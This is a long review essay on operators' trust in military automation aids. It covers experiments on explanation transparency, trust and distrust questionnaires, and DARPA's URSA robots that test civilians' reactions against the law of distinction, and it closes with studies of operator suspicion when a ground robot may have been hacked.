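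Over three missions, RoboLeader made 18 proposals, six of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from messages in which the commander confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared.

In each experiment, 20 people saw only the proposal. Another 20 also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The remaining 20 saw the proposal, the reason, and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report. All the extra information belongs to level 2 of the Army's model, so the experiments compare amounts of reasoning and do not test forecasts.

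In the second experiment, the map now showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route, and RoboLeader gave much longer explanations that listed every hazard and how much weight it carried.

| | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
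| Targets found on camera | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 59 | 54 | 62 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Targets found on camera | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 51 | 52 | 52 |

In the first experiment, participants who were given the robot's reason accepted about two thirds fewer wrong proposals. They rejected hardly any more of the right ones, so the reasons helped them tell good advice from bad rather than just making them more suspicious of all of it. This is the best evidence in either experiment that explanations can reduce uncritical acceptance.

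Adding the age of the report undid almost three quarters of that improvement. Wright and colleagues thought the age made the situation more ambiguous, which encouraged people to defer to RoboLeader. They also describe the participants as overwhelmed, but it is hard to believe that a note a few characters long overwhelmed them. Perhaps participants didn't know how to use the age, for example whether a four-hour-old report of a bomb was too old to act on. A note that the commander had since cleared the road would have been much easier to use.

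The team called accepting a wrong proposal "complacent behavior", but in the first experiment it may partly have been caution. They had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so someone who cared only about safety could accept every detour without putting the convoy in more danger. Participants who were shown no reason for a proposal had little to weigh against that assurance.

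Wright and colleagues treat quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but their decision times don't settle the matter because some of the printed figures can't be right. For the wrong proposals in the first experiment, they give average times of about 6 to 8 seconds both for people who accepted and for people who rejected, but overall averages of only 3 to 4 seconds.

In the second experiment, people accepted few wrong proposals whether or not they saw a reason, but they rejected about four times as many right proposals as in the first experiment. Among those who saw the reason without its age, total errors rose from about 2.2 to 4.7 out of 18. Wright and colleagues took the low number of wrong proposals accepted as a sign that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm done by a confusing explanation, but the additional rejections of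 right proposals suggest otherwise.

Participants most likely refused more detours because they could now see hazards on them. They became more cautious about detours without becoming more accurate. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different people and the second task was harder. But a real convoy that rejects a correct proposal could drive towards the bomb, so a display that only makes operators refuse more often is not clearly an improvement.

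### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Western Australia that varied how much of its reasoning an automated aid showed and how often the aid was wrong. The 193 participants, who were students and other volunteers, each completed 120 missions. In each mission, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles, which could be ground, air or sea vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others would discover the vehicle. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, changed these figures.

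The aid recommended a vehicle and was 65% reliable for half of the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. It made mistakes by overlooking a hazard or miscalculating its effect. With medium transparency, participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle as bars. With high transparency, they also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The map showed the hazards in both conditions, so a participant with high transparency could notice that the aid had left out a thunderstorm, for example.

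Participants had to choose a vehicle and decide whether the aid's information was accurate, and the team counted a correct acceptance only if both answers were right. Participants correctly accepted 94% of the aid's right recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium. With high transparency, they also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and reported slightly less workload. Correct acceptances were less common with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid under medium transparency, but the difference was not significant under high transparency. Seeing the aid's reasoning therefore helped people avoid rejecting good advice from a poor aid.

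High transparency did not help participants reject wrong advice. With the 90% aid, they rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with high transparency and 67% with medium. Nor did high transparency simply make them more inclined to agree with the aid, or they should have rejected clearly fewer.

Gegoff and colleagues found that, among participants with high transparency, those whose aid was 65% reliable rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, 11 percentage points more than those whose aid was 90% reliable. They suggested that people stop examining explanations once an aid is usually right. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The reported probability of 2% comes from a one-sided test, the broader test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant, and participants with the 90% aid saw at most 12 trials with an error.

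Even if the effect is real, operators would accept fewer wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid. If each aid made 100 recommendations and every unreliable one were wrong, an operator would, at these rates, accept about 3.5 wrong recommendations from the 90% aid and 8.4 from the 65% aid.

A later experiment shows that the gain in speed depends on what the full explanation is compared with. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task and included a group who saw none of the aid's working. That group took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for students who saw only the final scores and 15.7 for those who saw the full calculation. Students were therefore faster with the full calculation than with only the scores, but no faster than with none of the working. The students who saw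 only the scores may have been redoing the calculation themselves.

The same experiment tested the concern that people who get a recommendation stop examining the evidence beside it. Each student worked with recommendations for half of the session and without them for the other half. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%, but students correctly judged the accuracy of the aid's information slightly less often, on 93% of trials instead of 94%. That drop was statistically significant, but an army would probably accept it in exchange for better choices. The extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation.

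Other experiments on similar tasks give less reason to think that showing an aid's reasoning helps people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students with a 75% reliable aid and found that the students used its advice more accurately when it showed its reasoning. But the paper also describes earlier experiments in which this transparency made people more likely to agree with the aid. In two of these, people still became better at telling right advice from wrong, though mostly by accepting more of the right advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling the two apart.

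### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Many of these studies also tested whether explanations raise trust. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the people who made the fewest mistakes reported the least trust. That is reasonable for an aid that was wrong a third of the time, and it shows why a designer should not aim for the highest trust score. There is also some doubt about what the scores measure.

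One of the most widely used trust questionnaires, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has seven items about trust and five about distrust, each scored from 1 to 7. The usual method reverses the distrust scores and adds up all 12, which assumes that distrust is the same as low trust. Suppose one operator averages 6 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items, because the aid has been dependable but might still be wrong about the next man. Another averages 4.6 on trust and 3 on distrust, because neither feeling is strong. Both score about 57 out of 84. An army might much prefer the first operator, who would presumably use the aid and keep checking it.

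*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reports a factor analysis of 503 completed questionnaires from six Army studies of people working with software agents. Factor analysis looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The team found two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, and recommended scoring them separately.

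The 503 questionnaires came from only 91 people, because participants filled one in after every trial, and 322 of the questionnaires came from 40 people in two of the studies. The team therefore repeated the analysis with one questionnaire per person and found the same two groups. Trust and distrust were separable but far from independent in this smaller sample. Their correlation was 0.69 after the reversal, which means they shared nearly half of their variance.

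The wording of the items may also partly explain the split. All five distrust items are negative statements and come first, followed by the positive statements. People often answer negative and positive statements somewhat differently whatever the subject, and the paper doesn't rule out this effect. The team's significant result on a goodness-of-fit test also counts against the two-factor model, but the paper treats it as support. Large samples often produce such a result, so this is a minor problem for the 503 questionnaires and a bigger one for the 91.

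The team then applied the separate scores to an experiment that is close to the insurgent search. Twenty people worked with an aid that classified people as threats, in four scenarios of about 16 minutes. The average scores, on the questionnaire's seven-point scale, were:

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Aid hides its reasoning | 4.67 | 2.42 |
| Aid shows its reasoning | 4.97 | 2.23 |
| Aid also shows what it has inferred from the operator's input | 5.16 | 2.14 |
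| Operator must fill in missing reasoning | 4.50 | 2.55 |

Showing the reasoning made no significant difference to either score. People trusted the aid less when they had to supply the missing reasoning than when they saw what the aid had learned. This drop was clearly significant with the usual combined score, but only marginally significant with separate scores.

In every row, trust and distrust move in opposite directions, as one would expect if they were two ends of one scale, so these scores are weak evidence for Wright and colleagues' argument that scoring the two separately gives extra insight. Better evidence is that trust was linked in all four scenarios to how reliable people thought the aid was, while distrust was significantly linked to it in only one. With 20 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

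Still, researchers lose nothing by reporting the two scores separately. Boyce's team used a version of the same questionnaire and added the items together, so the totals don't show whether the students who saw the robot's reasons came to trust it more or distrust it less.

### Does the operator have time to read it?

Explanations could distract an operator who should be watching the video. This risk is hard to assess because the experiments gave it little chance to appear. The students who watched the robot's map had no video, and the Australian participants had only one task. Participants in the RoboLeader experiments did have cameras to watch, but the simulation paused from when they acknowledged a proposal until they decided on it. They therefore could not miss a target while reading the reason, as an operator on a real street could.

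Even with the pause, the longest explanations may have led people to find fewer targets. In the second RoboLeader experiment, people who saw each reason with its age found about 40 targets, compared with 48 for those who saw the reasons alone, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The much shorter explanations in the first experiment had no visible effect on the number of targets found, and participants who saw the reason without its age raised fewer false alarms than those who saw no reason.

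The extra time may be acceptable. In the 2025 vehicle experiment, seeing how the aid reached its answer added an average of 3.6 seconds to each correct decision. For the 14 flagged people in the market, that would add about 50 seconds to the seven minutes it takes to check them. A reason that shows the operator where to look could shorten the check. But the students in the experiment were comparing numbers on a still display, and an operator who is also driving might take much longer.

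### When a reason makes a mistake convincing

A reason can also make a wrong label more convincing. Adding "long object under coat" to "insurgent" makes it sound as if someone has looked. The mixed results on wrong advice make this a serious concern, and the best explanation for them may be differences in what operators could check. RoboLeader's reasons helped when participants could compare a reported bomb with the commander's latest message. The Australian participants could compare the aid's calculation with the hazards on the map, but some of its errors were small arithmetic mistakes that took effort to find.

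Expertise probably matters too. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) studied how controllers judged software agents that issued instructions to aircraft. The controllers considered whether an agent had picked out the relevant aircraft and whether its plan suited them. They often found that the agents fell short of good controlling, and adjusted their trust accordingly. A soldier who knows how people carry rifles could judge a label similarly if the screen showed which object had triggered it. Most of the students in the other experiments had no such professional standard.

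Explanations seem to help people understand a system. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, found that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than they improve trust. The review proposes adjusting the detail and timing of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. For a ground robot, that could mean showing a single mark on the video while the operator is driving and a fuller reason once the robot has stopped.

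Marking the suspicious object seems the best way to show the robot's reason for a label. The operator has nothing to read and can see which evidence to judge. But at 200 metres, a marked smudge under a coat could be a rifle or a pipe, and the mark may only make the label look well founded.

RoboLeader gave its reasons in short scripted messages, and the Australian aid could display its full calculation. Modern image-recognition software is harder to explain because it usually learns from examples and has no list of reasons to show. Developers have to add a separate method that estimates which parts of the picture mattered, and that estimate can be wrong even when the label is right. An operator might then reject a correct label because the estimate highlights a man's shopping bag instead of the rifle under his coat.

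## A robot that judges who is dangerous

Suppose the aid correctly detects a rifle under a man's coat and labels the man "insurgent". The label could still be wrong, because he might be an off-duty policeman or a guard on his way to work.

Software can recognise tanks more easily than insurgents. A tank has a distinctive shape and a hot engine, civilians rarely own one, and it is a tank whatever it is doing. An insurgent wears no uniform, drives an ordinary car and may carry something that looks like a tool. He is an insurgent because of what he does and whom he does it for. Developers can agree on which of their training pictures contain tanks, but somebody has to decide which people in the pictures were insurgents, and the pictures often don't show enough to tell.

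People also misjudge who is dangerous. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) cites the case of three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. It also describes a hypothetical police drone with a perfectly working camera that watches a game of airsoft, sees a woman shoot a rifle at a man, and disables her with a Taser.

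### What the law asks

The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to make this judgment. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, states that the parties to a conflict "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants", quoted in *Practice Relating to Rule 1* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). This requirement, known as the rule of distinction, is also the first rule in the *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. Customary rules bind even states that never ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

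A second rule, which matters more for insurgents, is that civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's reading, the act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Firing at a patrol meets this test, but selling bread to the people who fired does not. The ICRC also holds that people whose continuing job in an armed group is to fight can be attacked even between operations.

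A camera can record some of the relevant facts, such as a man firing a rifle or burying something beside a road. It can't establish whether a man who is doing neither belongs to an armed group. For example, two men buying bread would look the same on video even if one commanded a cell of fighters and the other had only helped to plant a bomb last week, as a favour to a cousin, and had done nothing since. On the ICRC's reading, soldiers may attack the commander but not the other man, though they may arrest either.

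An "insurgent" label can also become wrong over time if it stays attached to someone who has stopped taking part in the fighting. Even soldiers' status can change quickly. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical reconnaissance vehicle in a divided city. An AI assistant tells the operator that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. A drone then reports wounded soldiers, whom the law protects if they have stopped fighting.

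The Protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about the person's status. A flag leaves much doubt when only one in three is correct, as in the market.

### Sensing a weapon or reading a face

An aid could look for weapons or try to infer what people intend. Either way, its accuracy at that task is different from its accuracy at identifying insurgents.

Suppose four of the five insurgents in the market are carrying weapons, and so are six guards, policemen and nervous shopkeepers among the other 95 people. A perfect weapon detector would flag all ten, of whom 40% are insurgents, and miss the fifth insurgent, a lookout with a telephone. Better sensors can't improve this result, because the detector already identifies every weapon correctly.

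Now suppose the aid looks for agitation instead. Three of the insurgents are agitated, and so is one in five of the others, because a military robot has just driven up to them. A perfect agitation detector flags 22 people, but only three of them (14%) are insurgents. Its flags are also harder to check, because an operator can look at the long object under a coat but has no good way to confirm that a man's warm face means he is planning an attack.

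An experiment published in 2022 tested whether people trust these two kinds of judgment differently. The 118 participants, all psychology students at an American university, played soldiers travelling with a robot ahead of a motorcade. They stopped at 24 simulated city scenes. After about 20 seconds at each, the robot sent a text message that called the area safe or threatening and gave a reason. Half of the participants received physical reasons, such as a weapon seen on an X-ray camera, and the rest received psychological ones, such as facial temperature that suggested stress.

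The team made the scenes look more or less dangerous with broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. The robot's verdicts mostly matched:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes the robot called safe | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Scenes the robot called threatening | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Participants' threat rating | 1.55 | 2.61 | 3.54 |
| Participants' anxiety rating | 1.59 | 2.12 | 2.63 |

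On a five-point scale, trust in the robot's verdict was about 4 when the verdict matched the look of the scene and about 2.5 when it did not. The kind of reason behind the verdict made no significant difference to trust overall. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used written scenarios, found that people trusted physical sensing more.

The lack of a difference is weak evidence that people trust both kinds of judgment equally, because the two versions of the robot may not have seemed very different. Participants rated how much the robot was making psychological judgments, and the average was 3.24 out of 5 in the group given psychological reasons and 2.81 in the group given physical ones.

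The kind of reason did affect which participants trusted the robot. The table shows correlations between attitudes measured beforehand and trust during the task:

| Attitude | Physical reasons | Psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Confident in robots that judge people's psychology | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Dislikes interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |
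| Thinks automation either works perfectly or not at all | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but those in the last two are not. High expectations of automation were almost unrelated to trust here, unlike in the earlier studies of the perfect automation schema.

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in trust, which is a lot for a questionnaire. If it carries over to soldiers, two operators who receive the message "agitated speech" might treat the same man differently because one of them likes robots more. That would be a good reason to have the aid report weapons but not moods. However, the participants only rated their trust and willingness to act, and did not have to accept or reject a label.

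### Were the participants Bayesians?

The team described the effect of the scenes as consistent with participants acting as "Bayesian decision makers". A Bayesian would combine the evidence like this:

odds of a threat = prior odds × *S* × *R*

*S* is the likelihood ratio for the look of the scene, and *R* is the likelihood ratio for the robot's verdict. The formula assumes that the scene and the robot provide independent evidence. If the robot based its verdict on the broken windows, multiplying by both ratios would count the windows twice.

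Suppose 10% of calm-looking scenes and 90% of dangerous-looking ones contain a threat, and the robot has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A Bayesian would be 99% sure of a verdict that matched the scene's appearance and 50% sure of one that did not. The participants' ratings follow this pattern, but so would the ratings of someone who did not weigh the evidence and just rated the robot highly when it agreed with them.

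Changing the robot's accuracy would separate the two explanations. If participants learned that the robot had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a Bayesian's confidence in a mismatched verdict would rise from 50% to 92%, while someone who only wanted agreement would still rate it about 2.5. The experiment couldn't make this comparison because participants never learned how accurate the robot was, how common threats were, or whether any verdict was right. The team acknowledged that it therefore couldn't say how much trust would have been best.

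In one result, it looks more like participants actually weighed the evidence. When the robot reported a threat in a calm scene, with people standing near a bus stop, participants trusted it more if it had detected a weapon by X-ray than if it had detected agitated speech. A weapon is stronger evidence of a threat, so it should do more to outweigh the calm appearance of the scene. But this result came from a single scene, and the researchers noted that quirks of that scene might explain it.

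It makes sense to use the scene to judge the robot when the scene provides evidence about whether insurgents are present. If shopkeepers suddenly pull down their shutters as the patrol approaches, they may know something that the robot's camera has missed. But after months of shelling, a city's streets may be equally damaged with or without insurgents, so *S* is 1 and broken windows should not affect the operator's judgment.

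An operator who mistakes damage for a sign of hostility would badly misjudge the robot's flags. In the market, a flagged person has a 32% chance of being an insurgent. If the operator wrongly assumes that damage is four times as likely where there are insurgents, the estimate rises to 65%. On a tidy street, wrongly treating the lack of damage as equally strong evidence against insurgents would lower the estimate to 11%, and the operator might dismiss a correct flag. The experiment can't show how far participants made this mistake, because the dangerous-looking scenes combined more damage with more suspicious objects and more angry people.

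The error could also reinforce itself. If operators report more people on poor streets, the army will record more suspects there, and commanders will send the robot back. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), which analyses an unarmed, dog-shaped robot for the Dutch military, mentions a similar worry that police would use their robot disproportionately among already marginalised people.

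### DARPA's robots that test people's reactions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). The idea was that a robot could try to provoke a response that reveals intentions a camera can't see. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes the aim as identifying hostile people before any American troops come into contact with them.

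Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) reported DARPA's example of how such a system would work. A fixed sensor detects a person crossing a junction towards a military installation, away from the usual footpaths. A drone warns them by loudspeaker, and they run into a building. The system later detects the same person leaving by another door and heading for the restricted area again. A second drone sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third flies in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. The person keeps walking, and the system sends a human supervisor a summary of what it did and how they responded.

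An attacker could respond in any of these ways, but so could a frightened resident who ran indoors when a voice shouted at him from a drone and still had to get home.

Philip Root, the Army officer in charge of the programme, compared it to a checkpoint. In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), he described a van approaching at 55 miles an hour, which gives soldiers 15 seconds to decide whether it contains explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps a flare or warning shots, and the driver's response to each gives them information. Root said a van that ignores several signals isn't necessarily a target, but at some point it has "failed a number of tests".

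Civilians at real checkpoints can fail every test for a threat and be killed. The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* recounts an incident from American military logs that WikiLeaks published. In June 2005, a car carrying a family of 11 civilians approached a checkpoint at Hurricane Point in Iraq. The driver ignored hand signals and warning shots and accelerated. The guards fired at the grille and then at the driver, killing seven people, two of them children.

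Repeated tests work well only if a person who fails more than once does so for a different reason each time. Suppose a market holds 5 insurgents and 95 bystanders, and an insurgent ignores each warning 60% of the time and a bystander 20% of the time. If every response is independent, about one insurgent and 0.8 bystanders would, on average, ignore three warnings in a row, so about 59% of the people who ignore all three would be insurgents.

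But suppose half of the bystanders who ignore the first warning are deaf or don't understand the language, so they ignore the other two as well. About one insurgent and 9.6 bystanders now fail all three tests, so only 10% of those who fail are insurgents. The supervisor sees the same summary in both cases.

Root said that people might not hear the drone, and suggested switching to another signal, such as a laser on the ground or a popping sound. Varying the signal would help deaf people, but it would help less with people who panic or a parent determined to reach a child. An insurgent who knows about the tests can also pass them by following the drone's instructions.

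### What came out of the programme

DARPA awarded first-phase contracts worth $22.6 million. Nextgov/FCW listed four companies as recipients, while Kitware, a subcontractor, counted three teams and said only its own went on to the second phase. Kitware's software was to detect people, recognise them when they reappeared and identify what they were doing, using fixed cameras and cameras on drones and ground robots. The team planned to run field tests until spring 2022.

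Ravenswood Solutions, another contractor, supplied writers to develop the scenarios and 150 role players to act as hostile and non-hostile people and react to the system's prompts. With role players, researchers can know whether each person is meant to be hostile, which they could not in the student experiment. But role players show how scenario writers expect insurgents and bystanders to behave, and they know that nobody is going to shoot them. Root had said there was little data on how real people respond to such drones, so the writers had little evidence on which to base the scenarios.

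Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals* reports that DARPA measured success by comparing the whole system's sensitivity (hit rate) and specificity (the share of non-threats it correctly clears) with those of an unaided human who only watched. This is a better measure than a single reliability figure, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the system adds both machine perception and the ability to approach people. If the system did better, the gain might have come only from approaching people, and a soldier with a loudspeaker might have done just as well.

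Neither DARPA's programme page nor Kitware's account gives accuracy figures. They show that a team built the system and planned to test it outdoors, but not whether it could tell an insurgent from a bystander.

In a follow-on call for proposals in October 2020, DARPA said that threats were too rare for machine vision to pick out accurately just by watching, and that human judgment, despite its biases, remained "our most reliable method". It offered up to $1 million per award for ways a robot could approach people without raising tensions. For example, a vehicle might block someone's view of an American installation to test whether he moves to keep watching it or stays where he is, waiting for a bus.

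### The objections and the replies

The most serious objection is that the tests could frighten the people they are meant to protect. Root raised it himself, saying that the programme might end up "terrorizing the population" and that people would not respond well to a ground robot crawling into their personal space. He added that innocent suspects are often the angriest, so someone might throw a rock at a drone just because he was having a bad day. He proposed starting with mild signals, reserving harsher ones for people who had already aroused suspicion, and comparing the risks with those of sending soldiers to meet strangers at close range.

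That comparison is fair, since a surprised soldier with a rifle is more dangerous than a loudspeaker. But the robot would approach many people whom no soldier would have stopped. The Sociable reported that DARPA wrote in its own follow-on call that "even minor interactions such as an audio hail are escalatory" and that they increase the chance of false positives by changing how local people behave. The test can therefore cause some of the suspicious behavior that is then treated as evidence against bystanders.

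Paul Scharre, one of the programme's ethics advisers, told Defense One that he was comfortable with automation that presents facts, but less so with automation that makes judgments (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019). Root replied in the same article that the system would act autonomously only while suspicion was low and would involve humans more as suspicion rose. DARPA also says that humans make the final decision on whether to escalate.

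This leaves an important part of the judgment to the machine, because software selects who looks suspicious enough to test. By the time a human takes over, the person being tested already has a record of failed tests. Following Scharre's distinction, a better summary would give the supervisor a fact to interpret, such as "did not stop after two spoken warnings in English", rather than an interpretation such as "hostile intent likely".

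Root said that the patrol would give non-combatants every chance to leave, and that "anyone left would then have hostile intent". Moments later he corrected himself, saying that people who stay outside may have good reasons and may not be hostile. His correction is also right in law, because ignoring a drone is not taking a direct part in hostilities, and civilians who stay after a warning are still civilians.

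Critics of unarmed robots also worry that someone will arm them later, a concern the Dutch analysis mentions. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), DARPA requested $15 million for autonomous urban air and ground patrols that could escalate force, with both lethal and non-lethal capabilities in development. The request shows that DARPA was interested in armed robots for patrols very similar to URSA's, but the description does not mention URSA, so it is not evidence that DARPA meant to arm URSA's robots.

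DARPA's broader response was to involve ethicists early. A panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met before the agency signed any contracts, and then every quarter to give written guidance. Scharre praised this because early advice can still change a design, but neither he nor Root gave an example of a change that resulted. DARPA has since started the ASIMOV programme, which aims to lay the groundwork for ethical benchmarks for autonomous systems and has its own advisory group.

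Root also admitted that the system would not always be right, but said it would be better than "the nothing we have now". But soldiers already had their own judgment, which DARPA still considered the most reliable method a year later. To justify sending a robot to test people in the street, the agency would need to show that the robot improves on that judgment enough to outweigh the fear it causes.

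## Operators whose ground robot may have been hacked

The wrong labels discussed so far were accidents. An opponent who got into a robot's software could cause them on purpose, send the robot off its route, or change what the operator sees. In the main experiment on this problem, operators who were more suspicious performed worse, but the experiment doesn't support making operators less suspicious.

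### Errors that an opponent chooses

An opponent can deceive the aid without hacking the robot, for example by carrying a rifle in a bundle of farm tools. The camera still shows the street as it is, so an operator who looks closely has a fair chance of catching the mistake. If the opponent controls the robot, the video and the map may be false too. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario of this kind, in which hidden software changes a drone's route while another attack on the pilot's display conceals that the drone is off course.

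Reliability figures are a poor measure of this danger. In the market with 5 insurgents among 100 people, an aid with a 90% hit rate has a 10% chance of missing any given insurgent. An opponent who wants to get one bomber past the patrol only has to change one label. That change lowers the aid's expected reliability by less than one percentage point, which no operator would notice, but it raises the chance that the aid misses the bomber from 10% to 100%.

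An opponent who has hacked the aid can also choose when it fails. Operators get some practice at catching an aid's ordinary mistakes, but a hacked aid could label everyone correctly for a month and fail only during an ambush. Checking the label against the video may not help either. The check is useful when the operator and the aid make independent mistakes, but an opponent who controls both the label and the video can make them match.

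Most research on trust in automation doesn't cover robots that may have been hacked. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says researchers have studied machines that lose people's trust through incompetence but should also study apparent failures of integrity.

### Suspicion is not low trust

Suppose an operator learns that the aid labels everyone in a long coat an insurgent. The operator doesn't trust the aid but isn't suspicious of it, because the fault is obvious and doesn't seem deliberate.

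*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as simultaneously being uncertain, thinking harder about possible explanations, and perceiving that someone may intend harm. By this definition, an operator who is sure that someone has hacked the robot is no longer suspicious. Bobko and colleagues also concluded that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it.

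Bobko later worked on the hacked-robot experiment and helped write a questionnaire to measure suspicion. The questionnaire appears in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report on the Air Force research programme that also produced the 2015 insurgent search. People rate how much they agree with 20 statements, such as "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual", on a five-point scale.

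Researchers disagree about how separate suspicion is from trust. Lyons (2015), an Air Force researcher, presented trust, distrust and suspicion as unrelated dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust inhibits suspicion. In *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) found that their data best fitted a model with one general factor behind all three. But they measured how trusting or suspicious people generally are, so a normally trusting soldier can still become suspicious when a robot turns down the wrong street.

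Suspicion takes mental effort, so Calhoun and colleagues predicted that busy people would be less capable of it. To test this, they gave 261 students an existing simulated convoy task and added an aid that recommended routes. The students were told that enemy agents might have hacked the aid. If the prediction is right, an operator would be easier to deceive while answering the radio. Their report also gives preliminary results from another study, with 370 participants, in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. An operator who is suspicious at the start of a patrol may therefore become less so as it goes on.

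### Eight missions with a Sentinel

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested 32 US Air Force officers in eight simulated missions with a ground robot, some of which included a cyber-attack. A warning system, the Sentinel, was supposed to detect attacks, and the officers had to decide how to respond. The researchers scored each officer and the Sentinel together on how desirable the response was and how long it took.

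The University of Virginia, where Horowitz worked, had already helped flight-test its Sentinel technology on drones. According to Security Affairs, Sentinel looks for "illogical behavior" compared with the vehicle's normal operation. Horowitz said a detection could alert the operator and start an automatic recovery.

In the experiment, the Sentinel sometimes missed an attack or sent a false alert. The officers handled false alerts well, and 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. They did worse when the Sentinel missed an attack. In those cases, 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the team classed 21.9% as over-reliance. These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 out of 64 responses, so there were probably two missions of each kind.

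The officers became more suspicious when an alert accompanied an attack, but not when the alert was false. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, suggest that an alert prompts people to look for more information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. The officers also became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond during attacks that the Sentinel missed.

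This is encouraging, because the officers' suspicion depended on more than the alarm. But they may have had little reason to follow the alarm. If the other four missions were two detected attacks and two uneventful drives, half of the alerts were false and half of the missions without an alert contained an attack, so the Sentinel was no better than chance. Kim and colleagues planned this balance for their follow-up with drones, which had three scenarios of each kind. This balance simplifies the statistics, but officers might well investigate less if the Sentinel were nearly always right.

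### Did suspicion make the officers worse?

The main result was a statistically significant negative relation between suspicion and performance, though the relation could still be weak. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analysis treated all 256 responses as independent, a correlation of 0.12 would be enough, and that would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in performance.

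Suspicion could plausibly have caused the worse performance. An officer wondering whether the map is false has less attention for choosing a response, and searching for more evidence takes time.

But difficult missions could produce the same relation even if suspicion did no harm. Suppose officers average 90 points out of 100 in easy missions, with a suspicion score of 2 out of 5, and 70 points in hard missions, with a suspicion score of 3.5. Within each kind of mission, suspicious officers do as well as the others, and the standard deviations are 15 points for performance and 0.75 for suspicion. The correlation across all missions would be about −0.39. The reported results somewhat resemble this example, since the missed attacks both raised suspicion and produced many of the poor responses.

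The measures of suspicion and performance may have added to the problem. The 20-item questionnaire includes statements about how clear the situation was. If the officers responded to similar statements, their suspicion scores partly measured how confusing the mission was. Slow responses also counted against performance, so if suspicious officers took longer to investigate, their performance scores fell even when they made the right decision.

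Time is probably not the whole explanation, because the 2017 paper reported a negative correlation between suspicion and the quality of the response. However, in the doctoral dissertation *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay more cautiously called a link between suspicion and performance through response time "possible". The dissertation also reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means more suspicious officers responded faster, the opposite of what the 2019 paper describes for missed attacks. Perhaps Gay scored time so that faster responses got higher numbers.

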